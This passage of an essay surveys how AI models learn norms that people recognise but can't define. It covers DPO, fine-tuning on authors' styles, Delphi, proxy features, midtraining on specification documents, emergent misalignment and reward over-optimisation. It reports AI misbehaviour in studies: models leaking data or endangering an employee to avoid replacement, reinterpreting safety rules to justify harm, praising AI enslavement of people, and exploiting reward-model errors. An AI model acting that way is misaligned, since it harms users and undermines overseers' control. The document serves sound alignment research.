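The program puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model's own weights until the formula predicts the judges' choices well. In the two-joke example, the probability of the clean reply rose from 0.80 to 0.973, and the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is about 0.2. The probability of the crude reply fell from 0.20 to 0.027, which gives a logarithm of about −2.0. The difference between the logarithms is 2.2, and multiplying it by a β of 0.5 gives the original gap of 1.1.

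DPO is simpler to run, because a developer needs only the original model and a file of comparisons, but it has drawbacks for a norm that nobody can define. The formula uses only how the likelihood of one reply changes relative to the other, so training may make both less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The model might then give replies that no judge compared.

The other drawback is that basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons collected at the start, the program using it to learn the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people should keep judging the program as its behaviour changes. A developer using DPO can do much the same by having the panel compare the trained model's new replies and then training again.

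### Imitating the style of 50 authors

Readers can often recognise a favourite novelist's voice in a paragraph but could not write rules for producing it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether language models could write in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For comparison, they paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words.

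The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which contained 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen in the passage. Five doctoral students of English literature helped choose the extracts and wrote the descriptions.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained the model to write each extract when given its description. They excluded the original passages that the writers and models had to emulate. The training used only imitation, without a reward model or comparisons.

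Readers saw a human passage and a machine passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, when also shown the author's original passage, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work. The revised version of the study also had 516 general readers, all college graduates, compared with 131 in the first version.

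In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the machine, and a ratio below 1 means that they favoured the human writer. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closeness to style | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.29) | no clear preference |
| Prompted models, quality of writing | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.28) | favoured the machine |
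| Fine-tuned models, closeness to style | 8.16 (4.69 to 14.2) | favoured the machine |
| Fine-tuned models, quality of writing | 1.87 (1.16 to 3.02) | 5.42 |

An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to readers choosing the machine about 74 per cent of the time. The ratio is so large because it divides the odds of choosing the machine, roughly 2.85 to 1, by the odds of choosing the human, roughly 1 to 2.85.

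The prompted and fine-tuned models did not cover all the same authors, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared them on the 30 authors that both covered. Fine-tuning raised the machine's success rate by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. The gains were no larger for authors with longer collected works. The trained readers agreed fairly well about the fine-tuned passages, with a kappa of 0.54 for style and 0.67 for quality. In the first version of the study, the general readers hardly agreed.

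Some of the improvement may have come from the model no longer sounding like a chatbot. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram flagged most strongly, and clichés explained about 16 per cent of this link. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. But readers judging style had the author's own passage for comparison, so the model had probably learned something about the author as well.

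The experiment has other limits. Each fine-tuned model supplied a single passage, which readers compared with three human ones, so the result for fine-tuning depends on just 30 machine passages. None of them was long enough to show whether a model could sustain a voice through a novel. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow a description of a style better.

Even so, the study is good evidence that fine-tuning can convey a norm of style better than a description and a few examples can. It is weaker evidence about moral norms. An author's style is all in her text, and every paragraph she published is an example of it. But whether a remark is tactful depends on who says it, to whom and after what, which the words alone often don't show. Han Kang's books are also enough to establish how she writes, without a panel, whereas a community may be divided over what is decent.

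Mistakes also matter more in some tasks than in others. A model that beats trained writers three times out of four has done remarkably well, but a chatbot that insults one grieving person in four has not done well, even if it comforts the other three and its average reply is kinder than most people's.

### Delphi's moral verdicts

Researchers have also used imitation to teach a model moral judgement directly. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements, most of them about everyday situations. A user described an action, and Delphi answered with a short verdict such as "it's rude". In the Carnegie Council interview *Any progress in building moral machines*, the philosopher Colin Allen explains that Delphi's developers used much narrower training data than GPT-3's and expected this to give more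 focused and appropriate answers.

Human judges accepted about 92 per cent of Delphi's answers to test questions. Delphi could also adjust its answers to some changes of circumstance. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It would be hard to reproduce these judgements by giving each feature a fixed score.

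But people who tried Delphi online soon found that it would rate genocide as acceptable if the question added that the genocide made everybody happy. Members of any panel would easily recognise this as wrong. The crowdworkers judged everyday situations and had probably never seen such a case, and the pleasant phrase at the end seems to have affected the model's answer more than the rest of the question did. A model can have a high average score and still make errors like this, because the test contains almost no questions of this kind.

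### Collins's objection and a reply

The sociologist Harry Collins offers a deeper explanation for failures of this kind. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024, *AI & Society*), he argues that knowledge belongs mainly to groups, and that people acquire it by growing up and working in them. Children learn their native language and first moral concepts at home, from a few people who mostly agree. Collins speculates that a parent who calls a rattle "rattle" every time is already teaching the child what truth is, and that a moral sense develops from there.

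A language model has no such childhood. It starts with written text, which children meet only at school, and it takes in everyone's writing at once. On the internet, the values that hold a society together appear alongside the views of cranks. A model can tell them apart only by statistics, such as how often each occurs, and the most vocal people online may not hold the values their society shares. Collins adds that a human baby who could read but had only the internet to learn from would do no better.

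He calls fine-tuning on human judgements retrospective socialisation. He compares developers to surrogate parents who arrive late and correct particular answers, but the model lacks the foundation that such corrections assume in a person. As evidence that this doesn't fully work, he quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 could still generate harmful content after being trained to refuse dangerous requests.

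This claim leaves open the possibility that a machine could learn a community's norms. Collins thinks that a machine able to understand speech and recognise objects might one day grow up in a family, and he doesn't regard either ability as out of reach. A sequel, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information.

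In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) tested part of this argument with a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 language models they tried recommended switching. Ten people also answered with reasons, and all of them considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat.

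The researchers think that people brought an understanding of life to the puzzle that the models could not get from text, since nobody had yet written about the puzzle. But the comparison was uneven, because Collins and Thorne set aside four of the 14 human replies, including a bare "yes" and an unexplained "no", while counting models that never mentioned the apocalypse. They had also just explained the ordinary puzzle to the human participants, who may have taken the apocalypse as a hint that the answer had changed. Models have improved a great deal since then, so somebody would need to repeat the test with a new puzzle.

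Much of the best reply to Collins comes from his own work. He has long argued that someone who spends enough time in a group's conversation can learn to talk like a member without doing the group's practical work. When judges question both, they sometimes can't tell such a person from a real member. If people can learn that much from talk, a model might learn a good deal of it from a record of talk. Collins and Thorne also expect language models to handle the goat puzzle within a year or two, once people have discussed it in writing. They take this to show that the intelligence lies in the people, but it also suggests a remedy, because a developer doesn't have to wait for people to write about a norm. A panel can put its unspoken understanding into writing by judging cases one at a time, and the developer can fine-tune the model on those verdicts.

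Collins could answer that training on ten thousand verdicts on jokes is still not equivalent to an upbringing, and that the difference will show as soon as the model judges a joke unlike any of them. Delphi's approval of genocide supports him. But his objection is then a prediction about unfamiliar cases, and it leaves open how many familiar ones a model can learn to judge as the panel does.

He also recalls the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that chess grandmasters grasp the whole board in a way no program could match, and predicted that no computer would ever beat one. Dreyfus may have been right about grandmasters, but computers won anyway, mostly by calculating further ahead. A language model could likewise reach a community's verdicts without having grown up in it. But the rules of chess determine who has won, while only the people who share the norm can decide whether a joke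 is tactless.

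## How the same examples can teach a different norm

A model can agree with human judges on every training example and still learn a different norm from theirs. Suppose a publisher wants a model to recognise obscene passages, and a panel labels 160 of 500 passages obscene. Those 160 all contain slang, because the publisher happened to take them from internet forums. The other 340 come from edited novels and contain no slang.

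| | Contains slang | No slang |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 160 | 0 |
| Not obscene | 0 | 340 |

Slang is a proxy feature here, because it accompanies the norm in the training examples but is not the norm itself. A model that rejected all slang and ignored sexual content would reproduce the panel's 500 verdicts, and so would a model that rejected obscenity and ignored slang. The two models would give different verdicts only on passages that belong in the empty cells, such as an explicit scene written in polite language, or teenagers arguing about football in harmless slang.

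The examples don't show what to do in either empty cell, so four norms fit them equally well:

| Norm | Explicit scene without slang | Harmless slang |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obscenity | reject | accept |
| Avoid slang | accept | reject |
| Avoid both | reject | reject |
| Avoid obscenity only if it contains slang | accept | accept |

Real passages also differ in length, subject, period and much else. Ten yes-or-no features would allow 1,024 combinations, and 500 passages could not include them all. Another 5,000 passages from the same forums and novels would still include no obscene passages without slang and no passages with slang that weren't obscene. A few exceptions might not help much either, because if three of the obscene passages had no slang, a model that rejected only slang would still match the panel on 497 of the 500.

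### What decides between norms that fit equally well

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the examples can't settle the matter:

odds after the verdicts = odds before × (probability of the verdicts under "avoid slang" / probability of the verdicts under "avoid obscenity")

Both norms predict all 500 verdicts equally well, so the verdicts don't change the odds between them. If "avoid slang" was 20 times as likely as "avoid obscenity" before fine-tuning, it is still 20 times as likely afterwards.

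A passage from an empty cell changes this. Suppose the panel misjudges 5 per cent of passages and rejects an explicit scene that contains no slang. The fraction for that verdict is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. A second such verdict makes "avoid obscenity" about 18 times as likely as "avoid slang". The calculation shows how two well-chosen passages can carry more information than the other 500, although fine-tuning does not literally perform it and a model might just memorise the two passages as exceptions.

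Without such passages, which norm the model learns depends on how easy each one is to learn and on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Slang is easy to detect from single words, whereas obscenity depends on what happens in a scene. A small program with no knowledge of English would probably learn to detect slang. A language model has read many arguments about obscene books, so it may already represent obscenity well enough for fine-tuning to use that representation.

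Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* speculates that a model may pick up values that come up often in the early training data, or that are easy to express in terms of what it observes directly, such as a particular sequence of words. It may also pick up values so common in its original training text that it only has to learn to point to something it already represents. Slang is easier to express in terms of the words the model observes, but obscenity may be more familiar to it from the original training text.

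The developer's choice of labels could also matter. If the model is trained to answer "obscene" or "not obscene", the word connects the verdicts with what the model has read about obscenity. If the answers are "A" and "B", or if the panel only compares passages, the model gets no such hint. However, the hint may also lead the model to apply the idea of obscenity it learned from the internet where the panel's idea is different.

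### Documents that change what the examples teach

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far earlier training can determine which norm a model learns when several fit the same examples. They added a stage between the model's original training and its fine-tuning, in which it trained on invented documents that discussed its specification and the reasons for it. They then fine-tuned the model as usual on examples of the wanted behaviour.

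In the researchers' simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples were chats in which the model expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A person might have these preferences because she favours affordable things, because she favours American things, or simply because of the taste. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, one on documents about each specification. The documents in the published *Model Spec Midtraining* collection include a survey of Llama's cheese preferences and a review of an organic Monterey Jack, written as if by Llama.

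Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on the cheese chats. The copy trained on the documents about affordability now consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion, while the other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese chats mentioned none of these subjects. The result held over four repetitions with different random starting points. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the same values less strongly, so the examples also had an effect.

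The documents described Llama's preferences and explained the reasons for them, so they left little for the model to infer. The experiment is still strong evidence that examples alone may not determine what a model learns, because the two copies had the same examples and learned different things. Similarly, the correct answers McDowell's pupil gave up to 1000 fitted more than one way of continuing the series.

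Li and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that matters more. They had a model handle a company's email, where it learned from the messages that the company might replace it. The model could try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification for this test drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model that knows little should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations of one question and one answer, with no email or tools.

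| | Harmful actions at the start | After fine-tuning with written reasoning | After documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

The middle column is the researchers' baseline, adapted from deliberative alignment, in which the examples include the model's reasoning about the specification. Training on the documents alone did much worse than combining them with the examples. The researchers started this test from models that had already learned to act as assistants because, as one of them explained in a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, they wanted to know whether the method could improve finished models.

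With the documents, Li and colleagues also needed only about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach the same result on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up when given up to 80,000 examples. Both methods then brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test was too easy to show which was better.

### Reasons and detailed guidance

The same researchers compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules. Another added explanations of the values behind each rule, and a third added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email test. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm:

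| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations worked better than subrules on this measure, but subrules also helped. This is encouraging for norms that people can illustrate more easily than explain.

Other groups have had more trouble with this kind of training. Google DeepMind researchers adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. Training on documents improved the model's behaviour on most of their tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged its other abilities. Early models could list their intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. The description of traits that worked best also explained how to weigh one trait against another and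 when not to follow one.

A related method did worse. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. The two copies gave different answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. After further training in reasoning, they behaved much the same in most realistic conversations and tasks, and on one test the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better. The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because these documents were stories about AIs in general, did not explain a specification, and were not followed by fine-tuning on good behaviour. But it shows that training on documents about a value may have little effect by the time a model is in use. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026)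 similarly found that the advantage of teaching compassion through documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning.

### When nobody can write the reasons

Li and colleagues could write down why their model should prefer cheap cheese, but nobody has managed to do the same for obscenity. A developer might still get some of the benefit from documents that rule out a wrong explanation without supplying the right one. For example, the panel can't define obscenity, but its members can easily say that they don't mind teenagers using slang about football. Documents that discuss such cases might steer the model away from learning to avoid slang. No one seems to have tested this on a norm that people recognise but can't define.

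It would be more dangerous to ask the panel for its reasons and train the model on the answers. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible reasons for choosing among identical stockings. If the panel's members sincerely but wrongly said that they objected to the coarse language, documents based on their explanation would teach the model to avoid slang, and all 500 verdicts would seem to confirm that explanation. In the cheese experiment, the model adopted whichever explanation the researchers supplied, and a model would presumably adopt a false explanation just as readily if it fit the examples.

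A model fine-tuned on examples without reasons will still favour some of the possible norms over others, because its original training text includes many explanations of why people find things obscene, tactless or funny. Some of those explanations are good, and a model that has learned them may generalise much as the panel would. But the developer didn't choose them and doesn't know which ones the examples will lead the model to apply.

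It is probably safest to write down only what the panel's verdicts confirm. If the panel says that slang doesn't matter, the developer can show it harmless passages full of slang and explicit passages without any. If the verdicts confirm the claim, the developer can write that reason into a document and use the passages as training examples of combinations missing from the original set.

### Training on one trait can change others

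In the slang example, the model learns a norm that is too narrow or irrelevant. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour not obviously connected to the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including praise for the idea of AIs enslaving people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

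In the controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model learned to write insecure code with or without such a request, but only the examples without one suggested that whoever was writing the code meant harm.

Insecure code is harmful, so these results do not show whether training on merely impolite material would have a similar effect. Two informal experiments have tested this. The question matters to a publisher that wants a model to write coarse dialogue without becoming coarse or malicious in general.

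In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the experimenter had Llama 3.1 8B write about random Wikipedia topics, then had another model add swearing without changing the facts. Two models checked the results and removed passages that were hostile to the reader or insulted people or places, which left about 2,000. The experimenter fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the polite originals, then asked both the general questions that Betley and colleagues had used.

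An AI judge gave the swearing model very low marks, many of them undeserved. When a user complained of boredom, the model swore at length but offered to help work out what was wrong. The judge scored this answer 0 out of 100, despite explicit instructions to ignore profanity. The experimenter read the 75 lowest-scoring answers and found 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. In one of these, the model asked the user to track down a woman who it said had left it. The copy trained on polite text gave no malicious answers.

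The experimenter's main impression was that nearly everything the model wrote was in character for someone who swears a lot. Some answers were rude or selfish, and a few were nasty in the way an unpleasant person might be. They were less cartoonishly villainous than the answers of models trained on insecure code.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment* rests mostly on one person's reading of 75 answers, though relatives checked ten. The polite copy of the model also trained on all the originals, including those whose profane versions had failed the checks, so the two training sets did not match exactly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* notes that open models such as Llama seem far less prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o, so a larger commercial model might have changed more.

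For the other experiment, reported in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, the experimenter had Claude write 200 harmless answers about excrement and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on them. The model learned, for instance, to answer "Dog poo" when asked what someone might find on a pavement. When the experimenter asked it eight general questions 200 times each, it occasionally suggested something dangerous, such as mixing household cleaning products. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions did so less often.

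The experimenter did the work in an afternoon, and the control was imperfect because the model initially gave the excremental answers much lower probabilities. Its average penalty per word began at about 6 for those answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.25 and 5 per cent. Both penalties ended near 1, so training had to change the model more for the excremental answers, which may explain some of the difference in harm. Evans also pointed out in the comments that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce 1 to 2 per cent misaligned answers on these questions.

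Several people in the same discussion proposed that a model can write as many different characters, and that fine-tuning changes how likely each one is. A polite assistant rarely answers "Dog poo", so each such example makes a ruder or more chaotic character more likely, along with that character's other habits. Others suspected that any sufficiently abnormal training would cause misalignment. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* mentions an experiment by Anders Woodruff in which training on unusual aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers. One of the original researchers added that training on popular preferences did not. Both explanations can account for these results.

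Woodruff's result is awkward for norms of taste, because an editor with original taste has unusual preferences almost by definition. The control with the computer-security class suggests a precaution for a publisher that wants coarse dialogue. Each training example could include the request for it, with the character and the scene, so that the examples fit a good novelist at least as well as a foul-mouthed assistant. The publisher should still test the model on requests unrelated to fiction.

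### Copying habits along with the norm

Newcomers have to work out which of a group's habits are compulsory. If everyone at a funeral wears black and one mourner also hums, a visitor should wear black but not hum. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this distinction. They studied what models pick up from conversations while in use, without fine-tuning, so their results bear only indirectly on training.

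The researchers invented 48 norms that models were unlikely to have encountered. One required a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, another the made-up word "gramblix" at the start of every message, and a third "drendal" in place of "and". Two models familiar with a norm discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer that was not. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the two models shared their reasoning. Otherwise they replied only "No response." The newcomer was a small model that often needed the help, so it had an incentive to learn the norm.

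Newcomers that only remembered earlier discussions hardly ever learned the norm, even when the model was a version of Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a step in which a model studied the transcripts and edited the newcomer's message before it went out. This helped a good deal, but more with some norms than others. It succeeded about 61 per cent of the time on norms that required a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only 17 per cent of the time on norms that required an exact count. Results also varied between two norms that differed only in the made-up word a message had to begin with. With one model and method, the newcomer followed the "gramblix" norm 62 per cent of the time and the "zorbax" norm less than 2 per cent of the time.

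Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was the lightning bolt, but the members also tended to use stars, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The editing model inferred that every message must contain all four. In another case it gave "velmish" as the norm and missed the real one, a star. Models that followed the true norm better generally also copied more of the habits. Methods that used information about which messages the group had refused copied somewhat fewer.

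The models had better evidence here than in the slang example, but they often failed to use it. The habits belonged to individual members, so the transcripts should have included accepted messages that followed the norm without a given habit, and the relevant cell of the table was not empty.

Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when copying has a downside. To test this in models, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the group wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Newcomers did not become more selective. With the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half. This may overstate the failure, because a sonnet at the top of every message also makes a lightning bolt harder to notice. One of the editing methods also instructed the model to match the communication patterns in the transcripts,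 so copying all of them is unsurprising. Anyone could also state these norms in a sentence, so a model that has difficulty with them might do better with tact, which its training data discusses, or worse, because tact is more complicated.

Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it fine-tuned the model on examples of doing so. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers explain that if nearly every example has the form "if X, then do Y", a model can do well in training by learning "always do Y". A developer teaching tact could make the same mistake by collecting only conversations with people in distress. The model might then console users who ask routine questions, such as when a train leaves.

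To find such patterns before training, the researchers had a language model read batches of examples, list recurring features, and count how often each occurred in a larger sample. Two patterns appeared in more than a fifth of the examples: opening by acknowledging the user's feelings, and opening by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. The researchers retrained the model without the examples that had one pattern, then did the same for the other. Openings that acknowledged feelings fell from 26 to 20 per cent of the model's replies, and openings that agreed or disagreed fell from 52 to 41 per cent. The model's score on the safety test they were trying to improve hardly changed, so they could not have detected either habit from that score.

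A publisher could look for slang in its 500 passages in the same way. But the method finds only patterns that a language model can name, and a person still has to decide whether each one is accidental or part of the norm. For example, an emotional opening may be irritating in a reply about software but necessary for tact in a letter of condolence.

### Strong optimisation exploits a reward model's errors

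A proxy feature does more damage when a developer trains a model to produce whatever a reward model scores highly. Suppose the reward model in the slang example has learned to deduct 2 points for slang and to add 1 point for vivid scenes, because the judges enjoyed vivid scenes in clean passages. It also counts explicit scenes as vivid. When a user asks for a love scene, the original language model writes an obscene scene with slang 60 per cent of the time (scoring −1), an obscene scene without slang 5 per cent of the time (scoring 1), and a clean scene 35 per cent of the time (scoring 0).

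The formula for the best possible model gives these results, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for leaving the original model:

| β | Obscene with slang | Obscene without slang | All obscene scenes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 5% | 65% | −0.55 |
| 2 | 46% | 10% | 56% | −0.35 |
| 1 | 31% | 19% | 50% | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 46% | 56% | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 88% | 89% | 0.88 |

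At first the training reduces obscenity, because it removes obscene scenes with slang faster than it adds obscene scenes without slang, a kind the panel never saw. With further training, it adds more than it removes. By the last row the model writes more obscenity than it did before training, but its average score has risen at every step, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the problem.

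Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern at OpenAI in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they had a large reward model label comparisons instead and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model. The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, but the score from the large one rose and then fell.

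They found that simple formulas fitted the large model's score. In one method, the language model writes many replies and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. Here the large model's score was close to

d × (a − b × d)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* are numbers that depend on the reward model. The score is highest at d = a / 2b and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally postponed the decline. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early and did not produce a better model at a given distance.

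The experiment can't show how soon the decline would begin with a human panel, because its artificial judge never tired or gave inconsistent judgments. Such training could exploit errors like that of Bai and colleagues' reward model, which strongly preferred a polished but false account of American elections.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported in 2024 that models trained with it also improved and then got worse, sometimes before finishing one pass through the comparisons. More recently, Google DeepMind tried it on Gemini 3 Flash. Training mostly made the rejected replies extremely unlikely, without making the preferred ones more likely. A version that limited this effect sometimes did slightly better than imitating good replies, but it was harder to keep stable,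 and the researchers concluded that it wasn't worth using.

A developer can save copies of the model at several stages of training and have the panel judge new replies from each. The best copy is the one whose replies the panel approves of most, and it may be from much earlier in training than the copy with the highest score.

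## Checking the model against fresh human judgement

When people recognise a norm but cannot define it, the only way to test whether a model follows it is to have people judge what the model does. Developers have no reference to check the model against, as they would have a dictionary for spelling. These judges rely on the same kind of recognition as the panel whose verdicts trained the model, and they may make the same mistakes.

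### Is the check circular?

A critic might say that such a test proves nothing, because the developer trained the model to agree with people and now presents people's agreement as evidence of success. Suppose the first panel mistook solemn language for sincerity in letters of condolence. The model would learn to write solemn letters, and a second panel that made the same mistake would approve of them.

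People supply the verdicts in both training and testing, but the test still tells the developer something because the second panel could have rejected the letters. To give a bad model more chances to fail, the developer recruits new judges from the same community, doesn't tell them which texts a model wrote, and includes kinds of case that were missing from the training examples. New judges won't share the first panel's quirks, and if they don't know who wrote a text, they can't mark it down because a model wrote it. A model that memorised verdicts, or learned to avoid slang instead of obscenity, will probably fail on the unfamiliar cases.

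This answer doesn't help with mistakes that a whole community makes. A second group of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would presumably have preferred the stockings on the right too. Experimenters can catch that bias by changing the order of the stockings, but only if they think to look for it.

It is also unclear what counts as a mistake when people's verdicts are the only standard. One workable definition is that a verdict is mistaken if the judge would withdraw it after rereading the case, learning the relevant facts and considering similar cases. By this definition the second panel could discover its own mistake, perhaps after reading twenty solemn letters in a row. But if everyone in the community would stand by a verdict after all this, the verdict is part of their norm. Someone can still criticise the norm, but testing whether a model follows it won't show whether the criticism is right.

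### The agreement ceiling

Human judges disagree with each other, so even a perfect model won't match every verdict. The highest rate of agreement it could reach with their judgements is called the agreement ceiling.

Suppose that two judges agree on 88 per cent of cases, that each case has one right verdict out of two, and that the judges err independently and equally often. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

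p² + (1 − p)² = 0.88

This gives *p* ≈ 0.936. A perfect model matches a judge whenever the judge is right, which is in 93.6 per cent of cases. A developer who demanded 97 per cent agreement with a single judge would be asking for a model that copies some of that judge's errors.

The ceiling is higher when the developer compares the model with a majority vote, since independent errors tend to cancel out:

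| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One judge with another judge | 88.0% |
| One judge with the majority of three others | 92.6% |
| Perfect model with one judge | 93.6% |
| Perfect model with the majority of three judges | 98.8% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that both judges make the same mistake on 5 per cent of cases and err independently on the rest. They would still agree on 88 per cent of all cases if each were right on about 93.2 per cent of the remainder. A perfect model would then match either judge on only 88.6 per cent of cases, while a model that made the shared mistakes and no others would match on 93.6 per cent. A developer who chose between the two models by their agreement with the judges would choose the worse one and could not detect the error from the results.

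The calculation also assumes that every case has a right verdict. If two judges disagree about a case because they have different standards, no model can be right by both standards.

### How many failures a clean test can hide

For some norms, how often the model fails badly matters more than its average score. Suppose judges read 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − f)^3000. That chance is 5 per cent when *f* is about 0.001, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on less than about 0.1 per cent of outputs. When judges find no failures, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of outputs they read.

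The bound of 0.1 per cent assumes that the judges notice every failure. If they miss a fifth, it rises to 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 per cent. The bound also assumes that users will keep making the same kinds of request.

At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a service that produces ten million outputs a day would produce 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but a model that fails once in 10,000 outputs would pass the same test about three times in four and would still insult or shock 1,000 people a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, judges would have to read about three million outputs without finding a failure.

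False alarms are also a problem. A judge who wrongly objects to 1 per cent of acceptable outputs will flag about 30 of the 3,000 even if the model never fails. Somebody then has to review each one, and the result depends on whether that person tends to uphold the judge's objections or dismiss them.

### Choosing what to test

Random outputs are a poor test of uncommon situations. If 1 per cent of requests are for letters of condolence, a random sample of 3,000 outputs will include about 30 such letters. Finding nothing wrong with those 30 shows only that fewer than about 10 per cent of the model's condolence letters are tactless. The developer can instead take 300 outputs of each of ten types. If none of the 300 outputs of a type fail, the failure rate for that type is below about 1 per cent. To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer weights each type's rate by how common the type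 is in use.

*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, used this kind of sampling to check its model judges. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request. All three agreed on 88.3 per cent of the responses. Agreement was lowest for the "covert" framing, both among the people and between the people and the model judges, which an overall average would not have shown.

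Pairs of cases that differ in one feature are useful for testing as well as for training. A model that ignores who tells the funeral joke gives the widow's and the guest's versions the same verdict, so it gets only one right. Its score of 50 per cent on single cases might go unnoticed in a larger average, but it never gets both cases in a pair right.

The developer also needs pairs in which the change shouldn't matter, such as a harmless remark with and without slang. Otherwise a model that changes its verdict after any change in wording would score well. Different people should judge the two versions in a pair, because anyone who saw both would guess that the difference was supposed to matter.

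People can also search for failures deliberately. They can find in minutes what random sampling might miss in 100,000 outputs, but the number they find doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The developer can measure how long each failure takes to find and how bad it is.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a large search of this kind at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers wanted a story-writing model that would never describe an injury. One language model, fine-tuned on amateur fiction, took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a very low threshold.

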